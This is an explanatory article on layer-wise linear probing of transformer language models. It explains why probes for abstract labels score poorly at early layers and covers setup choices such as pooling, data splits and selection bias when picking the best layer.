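# Layer-wise probing of language models: why early layers give poor results and where abstract meaning appears

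## What a probe measures and what the layers of a model do

Layer-wise probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds at each stage of its computation. A researcher runs labelled texts through a language model, records the numbers it computes at one layer, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict each text's label from those numbers alone. The researcher repeats this for every layer and plots the scores by layer to get a depth profile. Researchers use these profiles to argue about where in a model properties such as verb tense, the mood of a review or a social stereotype become readable.

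Probes for abstract properties often score poorly on the first layers. The usual explanation is that these layers have not yet computed the text's meaning. Judging this explanation requires knowing what a layer does and what a probe score can show.

### From tokens to a prediction

Today's chatbots mostly run on decoder-only transformers, a type of network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Given the sentence "In the cave, a bat slept.", the model first cuts it into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Short common words usually stay whole, but longer ones are often split. For example, a common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*).

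Each token has a number that corresponds to one row of a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that the model learned in training. In the 30-layer models of *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how models retrieve information from their input, each vector has 1,280 entries. These vectors make up the embedding layer, or layer 0. They don't yet depend on context, so the vector for "bat" is the same in "In the cave, a bat slept" and "In the game, a bat broke".

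Each layer brings in context through attention, the first of its two components. The model computes a query vector for "bat" and key vectors for "bat" and every token before it. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that token gets. The model then adds up a third set of vectors, the values, in proportion to these weights and passes the sum to "bat". A large weight on "cave" can shift the vector towards the animal, and a large weight on "game" can shift it towards the sports equipment. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that attention draws only on the current position and the ones before it. "Bat" therefore receives nothing from a later word such as "slept", and only the last token in a sentence can draw on the whole sentence.

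The other component is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, usually into a much larger space, applies a nonlinear function, and uses a second matrix to return the result to the original size. Once attention has added information from "cave" to the vector for "bat", an MLP can turn the combination into something that neither word's embedding held. Attention and MLPs divide the work only loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts.

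Neither component overwrites what was there before. Each adds its output to the vector at that position, and the running total is the residual stream. If one leaves out some rescaling steps, the total after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are what the two components of layer $k$ add. The word's own embedding thus remains a term in the sum at every depth, although later additions can swamp it or cancel it. It also follows that a probe "at layer 10" of the residual stream sees the total after ten layers and not the tenth layer's own contribution. Some researchers do probe a single component. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, trained their probes on MLP activations, and found similar trends when they switched to the residual stream.

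After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "slept", a full stop would probably rank high. Basic training scores the model only on this prediction and gives no layer a label marking the sentence as being about an animal.

### The linear probe and its scores

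A probe supplies the missing label from outside. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines the method broadly, as training a classifier to predict some linguistic property from a model's representations. The linear probe is the simplest version and the most common. For a yes-or-no label such as "this text is about an animal", it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

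Here $h$ is the vector from the chosen layer, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a single number. The product $w \cdot h$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ then maps $w \cdot h + b$ to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if $h = (2, -1)$, $w = (1.5, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$, the total is 1.5 and $p$ is about 0.82, which counts as a yes. Together, $w$ and $b$ define a flat boundary in the space of vectors, and the probe succeeds if this boundary separates most of the "yes" texts from the "no" texts. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, while the language model stays frozen. When there are more than two labels, softmax replaces the sigmoid and each label gets its own weights. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses this form to sort sentences into the five domains of the Big Five personality model, with a separate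 probe for each layer.

Researchers then score the probe on texts it did not see in training. Accuracy is the share of texts it labels correctly. To compute macro-F1, researchers give each label a score that balances how often the probe is right when it assigns that label against what share of the texts with that label it finds. They then average these scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. AUC (or AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" text gets a higher $p$ than a randomly chosen "no" text. The chance level is the score that guessing would achieve.

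The choice of score matters most when the labels are unbalanced. If 90 texts out of 100 are about animals, a probe that always answers "animal" has an accuracy of 90%, but its macro-F1 is about 0.47 and its AUC is 0.5, which is chance level. Chance also depends on the number of labels. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, one probe picks an item's position in a list of 20, where guessing gives 5%, and another picks one of 82 objects, where guessing gives about 1.2%. An accuracy of 40% would be far above chance on either task, but below the 50% that guessing gives on a balanced yes-or-no question. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell factual answers from stereotype-consistent ones. Their macro-F1 peaked at 0.845 in Llama-3.1-8B, a good score for a social label, against a chance level of about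 0.5.

A score well above chance shows that the property is decodable, meaning that this kind of probe can predict it from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a vector can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A score near chance may mean that the information is absent, or that it is present in a form that a flat boundary cannot separate. Barez and colleagues therefore list "the property is not encoded" among the conclusions that nobody should draw from low probe accuracy.

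### Where the layer-by-layer method came from

The practice of putting a linear probe on every layer goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. One of these networks, ResNet-50, sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet categories. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of held-out images. The error was 94% after the first of the network's sixteen blocks, 62% after the eleventh, and 31% after the last. It rose only once along the way, by one percentage point. In a second network, Inception v3, the classes also became steadily more linearly separable with depth.

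At first sight this is odd, because computation cannot add information about the input. Whatever block eleven holds, the network calculated from block ten. In information theory this is the data processing inequality: if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ cannot tell us more about $X$ than $Y$ does. Alain and Bengio answered with a lion. A photograph of a lion and the raw code of the same image file hold the same lion, but only the photograph is of any help to somebody who has to run. Deep layers hold no more information than the pixels do, and what improves is the format. (In a transformer this is true of all positions taken together. The vector at a single position does gain information, since attention brings it in from earlier tokens.)

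This result is narrower than later accounts suggest. Some of the improvement with depth occurs without any training. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw the probe error fall from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random. Their labels were also the classes that the networks were trained to predict. Training pushes the last layer to make those classes separable, so it makes sense that probes for them do best near the end. Probes for other labels can do best in earlier layers, even in the same kind of network. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) compared two concepts in image models. Accuracy for "snakes", which came from ImageNet's classes, rose steadily with depth, while accuracy for a visual pattern in which fine texture meets coarse texture was highest in the intermediate layers and comparatively low in the early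 and late ones.

Probing soon spread to language, and *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the field, says that many early papers found local features in the lower layers, much as vision researchers had. But language models are trained to predict the next token, which is rarely the label that a probe predicts. There is therefore no particular reason to expect probe accuracy to keep rising through to the last layer, and it usually doesn't. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested the vectors from every layer of several models on 32 tasks such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. Why linear structure is stronger in the middle than at the end remains an open problem, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

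### Words, grammar and meaning

The word "feature" covers very different things in this literature, and the bat sentence helps to separate them. Put it next to two others:

- In the cave, a bat slept.
- In the game, a bat broke.
- A winged mammal was dozing inside the cavern.

Lexical information is information about which words or tokens occur, regardless of what they mean together. The cave sentence and the game sentence share four of their six words. They also have the same grammatical structure, an opening phrase of place or occasion followed by a subject and a past-tense verb without an object, but they describe quite different events. The third sentence paraphrases the cave sentence. It describes the same event with different grammar, and the only words the two share are "a" and "the". A semantic abstraction is a representation of meaning that stays the same when the wording changes,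 so it would place the cave sentence close to its paraphrase and far from the game sentence.

A probe trained on an abstract label may not rely on an abstraction. A probe for "about an animal" could do well on many texts only because "cave" and "slept" appear more often in animal sentences than in sports reports. It might still fail on the winged mammal.

### What counts as an early layer

A common account of transformers matches these kinds of information to depth. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), early layers process token identity, position and syntax, middle layers integrate context into meaning, and late layers compress the result towards the output. But "early" has no fixed meaning. The same paper uses the word for layer 9 of a 16-layer model, more than halfway up, apparently because that was the shallowest layer it tested. Tumurchuluun and colleagues place their peak,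 at layer 15 of 32, in the "mid-layers", although it is proportionally lower than layer 9 of 16.

Other studies divide the layers differently. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) counts layers 1, 5 and 10 of a Gemma model as early and layers 15 and 20 as middle. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026), a study of Greek word order, places the middle region from about layer 5 to layer 19 and the late layers from 20 to 31, so layer 10 is well into the middle by its definition. *It's How You Ask* (2026) treats layers 0 to 7 of 28 as early, roughly the first quarter. *ShishuLM* (2025) draws on a scheme that ends the early stage at 20% of depth and the middle stage at 85%.

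A layer number means little without the total number of layers, so relative depth, the layer number divided by that total, is more useful. Layer 9 of 16 has a relative depth of 0.56, and layer 15 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.47. *ShishuLM* offers some support for this measure, citing comparisons of models of different sizes in which the most similar layers were at similar relative depths. Papers number layers slightly differently. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) counts from zero and divides by the highest layer index, so the last layer has a relative depth of exactly 1. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) leaves out the embedding layer, so its layer 0 is the output of the first transformer block. This difference matters near the bottom of a model because the first block's attention has already added context that the embeddings lack.

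*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) remarks that early layers "provide little signal of any kind". *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) probed several models for an emotion and the factors that make it up. Its scores fluctuated severely in the early layers and rose markedly in the middle ones, and the paper interprets the fluctuation as a sign that semantic concepts "have not yet formed". This interpretation goes beyond the measurement to a claim about how the model works, namely that early layers probe badly on abstract labels because they have not yet built complex semantic features.

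## How to run a probe at every layer

A layer-wise sweep uses the same texts, labels and type of classifier at every layer, so only the vectors change. Some setup choices can change the curve of probe performance across layers as much as switching models would.

### Preparing and splitting the texts

To probe for "this text is about an animal", a researcher could label a collection of news reports and nature writing by hand. Natural texts like these show how a probe would perform in practice, but the two classes will also differ in length and style, and the probe can use those differences instead of the property. Contrastive texts reduce this problem because they come in pairs that differ, as far as possible, only in the property, such as "In the cave, a bat slept" and "In the game, a bat broke". *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared ways of pooling tokens on 17 concepts. For seven of them,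 Agarwal built pairs by removing or replacing the concept's typical markers in a passage. The two versions could differ by at most 25 tokens, which kept the probe from using length to tell them apart.

An unintended difference between the classes can spoil the whole sweep. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) probed two large models for cognitive biases. In their first attempt, only the control prompts opened with an instruction to think carefully and rely on facts. The probes scored above 99% on held-out prompts, even at early layers, because the instruction alone was enough to separate the classes. Huang and colleagues then gave both versions an opening of the same form, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. With this design, accuracy for social biases was 93.9%. Part of that score may still reflect wording, because the two openings use different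 words, so a sweep also needs word baselines and control tasks.

Contrastive pairs can also make a task too easy. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, got AUCs of about 1.0 on pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", where every sentence carries an explicit marker of the group. In more realistic text, where many sentences carry no marker, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.75. Much of this drop is arithmetic. If a share $\alpha$ of the texts carries a marker and the rest hold no information about the label, then in Hai and Li's model no probe can exceed

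$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

however well it separates the marked texts, because choosing between two unmarked ones is a coin toss. With markers in 30% of texts, the ceiling is about 0.755. A score from contrastive pairs therefore can't be compared directly with one from ordinary prose.

The next step is to divide the texts into training, validation and test sets. A random division is often not good enough. If one template, such as "In the cave, a ... slept", supplies fifty sentences, some will land in training and others in the test set, and the probe can do well by recognising the template. Similarly, a probe trained on forty examples of "bat" labelled "animal" can do well on test sentences containing "bat" because it has learned about that particular word. A grouped split prevents this by keeping all sentences from one template, all sentences with one key word,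 or both members of a pair in the same set. Hai and Li kept templates apart in this way. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models for facts about spelling and grouped their examples by the word in question. They used three-fold cross-validation, which cuts the data into three parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other two.

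### Choosing the token and the site

The researcher now runs each text through the frozen model. Hooks, which are short functions attached to chosen points in the model, copy the vectors as the model computes them, so a single pass can collect vectors from every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, storing one vector per layer for 2,000 texts takes about a gigabyte at four bytes per entry. Storing every token's vectors for 100-token texts would take a hundred times as much, so researchers usually pool each text's token vectors into one per layer before saving them.

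Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector, the only one that can draw on the whole text. Mean pooling averages the vectors of all tokens. Because a linear probe only multiplies and adds, averaging the vectors first gives the same result as scoring every token and averaging the scores:

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j\right) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(w \cdot h_j + b\right)$$

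*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its mean-pooled probe in the second way. One practical advantage is that the token scores can be drawn as a heatmap over the text, as in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), to show which words push the result up.

Averaging dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry. Max pooling, which takes the highest value of each feature across the text, keeps that signal but is more sensitive to outliers, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains. That study classified texts by environmental, social and governance content. The last token worked best for the environmental task and max pooling for the other two. Attention pooling learns the weights of the tokens along with the probe, but the classifier is then no longer a plain linear probe.

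The pooling rule matters most in the earliest layers. At layer 0, the last token's vector depends on that token alone, so if every text ends in a full stop, all the vectors are identical and the probe can do no better than chance. Mean pooling averages the embeddings of all the tokens, which preserves a good deal of information about which words occur. Two sweeps of the same model on the same texts can therefore have quite different scores at layer 0 if they use different pooling rules.

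No single rule has done best in every experiment. In Agarwal's passages, which were mostly 300–500 tokens long, the last token reached an average AUC of 0.764, against 0.780 for the best of 19 rules, which pools over windows of tokens. The gap was larger on concepts of medium difficulty, from 0.042 to 0.113. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, used much shorter texts, averaging about 39 tokens in one dataset and 59 in the other. Their simplest probe, based on the difference between the average vectors of the two classes, scored about 0.60–0.65 in early layers with either the last token or pooling. In deeper layers the last token generally did better, at about 0.8. For sentiment, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that mean pooling scored 0.006 to 0.015 higher in three models, but none of these differences was statistically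 significant. Text length may explain part of the disagreement, since the last token's vector has to represent more text in a long passage. Pooling takes little compute compared with running the model, so it makes sense to save both versions and report both curves.

When the prompt asks a question, the choice of token also determines what the probe measures. Acharya and colleagues compared probing the word "cat" in a sentence that merely mentions it with probing the final token of a prompt that asks for the word's last letter. Activations at the word's own tokens show what the model represents about the word regardless of any task, while those at the question's final token may also reflect what the model computed in response to the question.

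Within each layer, a probe can be trained on the residual stream, the MLP output or a single attention head. Most researchers use the residual stream, because it holds everything that later layers can read at that position. The MLP output helps to identify which layer adds new information, but it can miss information that earlier layers have already supplied. A probe on a single attention head can locate a property more narrowly, but testing every head increases the risk of finding a high score by chance. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total.

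A less familiar option is the normalised input to the MLP. Before the residual vector enters the MLP, the model rescales it to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The result holds almost the same information as the residual stream at that point.

### Fitting and plotting

Some entries of a vector vary far more than others, so the researcher first standardises each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers must come from the training texts alone. Di Cicco followed this rule in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), which tested whether a model's activations predict that its code will work. He also used only the training texts to fit a principal component analysis, which compressed the vectors while retaining 95% of their variance.

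The probe itself is usually a regularised logistic regression. It picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a "yes" text and 0 for a "no" text, and $p_i$ is the probability that the probe assigns to "yes". The sum punishes confident mistakes, and the last term punishes large weights. Without this penalty, a probe with 4,096 weights can usually separate 1,000 training texts perfectly even if somebody assigned the labels at random. The penalty also explains why standardising matters: an entry with a small range needs a large weight to have any effect, and would pay more for it.

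The researcher has to choose the strength $\lambda$ without looking at the test set. Di Cicco tried five strengths at each layer and chose among them by cross-validation within the training data. Using one fixed value for all layers is simpler, but it can favour layers whose vectors happen to suit that value.

After fitting one probe per layer, the researcher plots the test scores against relative depth, with an interval around each point. Large models don't always need a probe at every layer. Acharya and colleagues probed 12 evenly spaced layers, including the embedding layer, and noted that this limited their resolution to about 0.08 of the depth. That spacing is too coarse to distinguish two onset layers that differ by 0.05.

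### Layer by layer and module by module

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of sites so far in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They used nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and recorded activations at eight sites in every layer: the two normalised inputs, the attention output, three points inside the MLP, and the residual stream after attention and after the MLP. The 24 tasks cover 31 languages and include news topics, sentiment and sarcasm. With 284 layers across the nine models, there were 54,528 combinations of layer, site and task. Every probe was a logistic regression on mean-pooled vectors.

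Odonnat and colleagues measured each result as a gain $g$, in percentage points of accuracy, over the residual stream at the last layer. They then asked how much one could gain by choosing the layer, the module (their word for the site), or both:

$$G_{\text{layer}} = \max_{\ell}\, g(\ell, \text{residual}), \qquad G_{\text{module}} = \max_{m}\, g(\text{last}, m), \qquad G_{\text{joint}} = \max_{\ell, m}\, g(\ell, m)$$

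Choosing both the layer and the site added between 2.0 and 4.1 points, depending on the model. Using the best layer of the residual stream gave only 39% of that gain on average. The best site was the normalised input to the MLP in eight of the nine models and the first stage of the MLP in the ninth.

The best depth for the normalised input was around 70% in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Odonnat and colleagues took the midpoint and proposed a fixed rule, which is to probe the normalised input to the MLP at 60% depth. In a 32-layer model this means the nineteenth layer. The average accuracies for the largest model in each family show how close the rule comes to a full search:

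| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | MLP input, 60% depth | Best layer and site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 64.3% |

Across all nine models the rule gained 2.44 points and recovered 86% of the joint gain. It helped on 21 of the 24 tasks and did worse on Korean sarcasm, tweet topics and, very slightly, Tswana news.

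Odonnat and colleagues chose the "best" layers and sites by their test-set scores, so those results are upper bounds, as they acknowledge. They also derived the 60% rule from the same test scores they used to judge it. The resulting bias in the rule's favour is probably small, because the rule is a single choice averaged over many tasks, but confirming that would require tests on new tasks and models.

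It is also unclear why the normalised input does so well. Normalising a vector can't add information about the text, and the same residual vector before normalisation was among the eight sites and never performed best, so the benefit must come from the format. Rescaling every token to a similar size stops a few very large vectors from dominating the average, and it may also suit a probe with a fixed penalty. The benchmark's probes trained on just 8 to 16 texts per label, for at most 100 iterations. Standardising is mentioned for the parallel image experiments but not for the language experiments. With more data and standardised vectors, the advantage might shrink. The rule is a sensible default for extracting good features, but it doesn't identify the layer where a property first appears.

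### A worked example, and the best of 32 layers

Suppose a researcher probes a 32-layer model for a balanced yes-or-no label, with 400 validation texts and 400 test texts. The numbers in this example are invented. The table shows six layers, including the best one on each set.

| Layer | Relative depth | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Standard error (test) | 95% interval (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
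| 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.025 | 0.47–0.57 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.025 | 0.53–0.63 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.024 | 0.61–0.71 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.020 | 0.75–0.83 |
| 20 | 0.625 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.020 | 0.77–0.85 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.022 | 0.70–0.78 |

The standard error measures how much an accuracy would typically vary if the researcher drew a fresh set of test texts. For an accuracy $a$ on $n$ texts it is

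$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}, \qquad \text{for example} \quad \sqrt{\frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{400}} \approx 0.020$$

and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. The interval at layer 0 includes 0.50, so that score is compatible with guessing. For AUC, Hai and Li give the spread that chance alone produces as $\sqrt{(n_+ + n_- + 1)/(12\,n_+ n_-)}$, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of "yes" and "no" texts. With 200 of each it is 0.029.

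Layer 20 seems to beat layer 16 by two points, or eight texts. Both probes were tested on the same 400 texts, so the uncertainty in this difference depends on how often they disagreed. Suppose the layer 20 probe alone got 26 texts right and the layer 16 probe alone got 18 right. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.017, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly –0.01 to 0.05, so the data don't show which layer is better. For scores without a simple standard error formula, a paired bootstrap can estimate the interval by redrawing the test texts many times, with replacement, and recomputing both layers' scores on each draw.

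Reporting 0.81, the highest test score in the sweep, would introduce selection bias, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by chance. If no layer encoded the label, every probe would have a true accuracy of 0.50. With a standard error of 0.025 and independent errors across the 32 layers, the highest score would average about 0.55, or 2.07 standard errors above the true accuracy. The probability that at least one layer would pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate would be $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or about 81%.

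Real errors are not independent, because all the probes share the same test texts and neighbouring layers hold similar vectors. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected inflation is roughly

$$2.07 \times \mathrm{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

A correlation of 0.75 between layer scores halves the expected inflation from picking the best layer, from 0.052 to 0.026. More test texts also reduce this inflation, while adding sites or pooling rules to the search increases it.

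The remedy is to choose the layer on the validation set and then report that layer's test score, whatever it turns out to be. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, wrote this down for models of brain recordings. With $M_\ell$ as the score at layer $\ell$, the chosen layer $\hat{\ell}$, the reported result $R$ and the selection penalty $\pi$ are

$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell} M_\ell^{\text{val}}, \qquad R = M_{\hat{\ell}}^{\text{test}}, \qquad \pi = \max_{\ell} M_\ell^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{\ell}}^{\text{test}}$$

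In the invented example, layer 16 scores best on the validation set, so the result to report is 0.79, and the penalty is 0.02. The researcher can also plot the whole test curve, as long as they don't present its highest point as the main result.

When there are too few texts for a separate validation set, nested cross-validation can replace it. Di Cicco had only 444 programming tasks. He set aside a random fifth for testing and used five-fold cross-validation on the rest to choose the layer and the penalty. He then refitted the probe on all the training tasks and scored it once on the test tasks. He repeated this with 50 different splits, and the average AUC was 0.881.

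The correction matters more in some studies than in others. Jeon and colleagues found that picking the layer on the test set raised the peak by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine of the 36, it also changed whether the best layer appeared to beat the output layer. Their models process brain recordings, and the effect in language models looks smaller. Acharya and colleagues found a difference of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) found that the top three candidate layers in each model it tested differed by less than 0.015 in partial correlation, so the choice among them could hardly change the result.

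When neighboring layers score almost equally well, choosing among them barely changes the score, but it is harder to tell where the peak is. Di Cicco searched only layers 29 to 36 of a 36-layer model, and the cross-validated AUCs for those layers all fell between 0.873 and 0.878. Layer 30 was best most often, but in only 16 of the 50 splits, so saying that correctness "peaks at layer 30" would have been wrong for the other 34. Layer 29 was best in 13 splits and layer 33 in 8.

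## Why early layers score low on abstract labels

The worst layers in a sweep are usually easier to identify than the best one. On abstract labels, the first few layers tend to score lowest, sometimes no better than guessing. Several mechanisms contribute to these low scores, and not all of them mean that the model hasn't yet computed the relevant information.

### Single words and bags of words

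At layer 0 the model has only looked up a vector for each token. Some models also include the token's position. GPT-2 does this by adding a second vector, as *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) explains. The vector for "bat" in fifth place then differs from the vector for "bat" in sixth, but neither depends on the surrounding words.

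A last-token probe at layer 0 can't distinguish "The film was good." from "The film was bad." because both end in a full stop. Without the full stops, the probe would get "good" or "bad" and score very well, even though the model would have computed nothing.

With mean pooling, the probe's score for a text is the average of its scores for the tokens, and at layer 0 each word's score is the same in every text. The probe is therefore a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word occurs. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so their averages are identical and no classifier can tell them apart. GPT-2's position vectors don't help, because their average depends only on the length of the text.

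A bag of words is often enough to predict a label such as "about an animal", but it works less well when the label depends on how the words combine.

### Moving information to the probed position

After layer 0, attention can start to bring information from earlier words to the last position. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that tokens direct a larger share of their attention to the five tokens before them in early layers than in later ones. They tested GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If a long review gives a clear verdict only in its opening sentence, that verdict may therefore take several layers to have much effect on the final token's vector.

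Lad and colleagues also deleted one layer at a time. The models still performed well without a middle layer, but performance collapsed without the first. They concluded that the first layer works more like an extension of the embedding than like a normal layer. This is almost exactly true of the first MLP in Pythia models, which run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP gets its input before attention has added any context. A probe on its activations is in effect another layer 0 probe, even if the plot labels it layer 1.

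From these and other experiments, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages. The model first combines nearby tokens into words and names, then builds features from context, then turns those features into candidate predictions, and finally sharpens the prediction. They add that the boundaries are fuzzy and stages can overlap. Researchers who say that early layers have "not yet built" semantic features are describing the start of the second stage. But Lad and colleagues identify that stage partly by a rise in probe accuracy, and much of their evidence for it comes from earlier probing studies. Using the stages to explain low early probe scores is therefore partly circular, although the first stage has more independent support.

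### Assembling words from tokens

Llama-2's tokeniser cuts "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything like "north" or "east". Before the model can use the word's meaning, it has to combine the pieces, a process called detokenization. The last piece is the natural place to combine them, because it is the first position from which attention can reach all the others.

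In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes on seven Pythia models, limiting each probe to a few neurons (the individual units inside an MLP). For 21 compound terms such as "social security", they looked for neurons that respond to the two words together but not to either word with a different partner. Many neurons seemed almost perfect, but on a much larger body of text they also responded to a variety of unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three of these neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

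A layer can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Superposition makes single neurons in early layers hard to interpret, but it doesn't necessarily lower the score of an ordinary linear probe, which can combine any number of neurons. Superposition alone is therefore a weak explanation for low early scores.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token, its neighbours and the tokens up to three places back. On most tokens, the probes could still identify the current and preceding tokens well into the model. On the last token of a name or a multi-token word, accuracy fell sharply in the early layers. The pattern held for 80,606 words from Wikipedia in Llama-2-7b. Feucht and colleagues interpret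 this "erasure" as a by-product of the model assembling tokens into a vector for the whole word, which replaces the separate pieces.

Erasure is less convincing as a way to detect words. Feucht and colleagues used it on Wikipedia articles to extract a vocabulary from Llama-2-7b. Of the extracted sequences, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but the method found under 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only about 5% of the sequences were words or names, although some others were meaningful phrases such as "gold medalists".

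In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether the model assembles words from their pieces. They took 10,000 English words that Llama2-7B receives in several pieces, and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces while keeping typical endings at the end. At each layer, a classifier labelled the final piece's vector as word or nonword according to its four nearest neighbours. Accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, rose quickly between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last piece it reached only 61%. Accuracy on abstract labels usually follows a similar pattern across layers, and here the cause is fairly clear. Whether a final piece such as "astern" completes a real word depends on the pieces before it, and in early layers its vector holds little information about them.

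Kaplan and colleagues then tested which word the vector represents. They split single-token words such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the vector at "ts" was closer to the embedding of "cats" than to any other token's. This was true for more than 80% of the words at layer 15. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own to compare with, so the researchers inserted the final piece's vector into a prompt instructing the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated 64% of these words correctly. It failed on 22.6% of them whichever layer the vector came from.

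Attention and the MLPs seem to play different roles in combining a word's tokens. In two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the one before it in the first two or three layers and then largely stopped. Later, some MLPs added vectors that resembled the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues removed only those additions, in about 5% of layers, the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little effect.

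Kamoda and colleagues later analysed the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer without running any text through the model. The weights give higher attention scores to nearby tokens and to tokens that belong together. For "tarian", one attention head gives its highest score to "Liber", and for "Jackson", another head's top three are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching, a causal intervention that copies activations from one run of a model into another. Llama2-7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reconstructs "error" badly from "err" and "or". Both words end in the same piece, so the difference must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at "or" from the successful run into the failed run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the result moved towards the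 model's normal representation of "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. Patching anything before that layer had no effect.

They then reversed the design, using pairs such as "folder" and "food" that share their first piece, "fo". Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the same layer's MLP output closed 53%. Attention apparently supplies information about the first piece, which the MLP combines with the second. The same pattern appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. The process took one to five layers in models that encode the distance between tokens by rotating the query and key vectors, and five to ten in models that, like GPT-2, learn a separate vector for each position.

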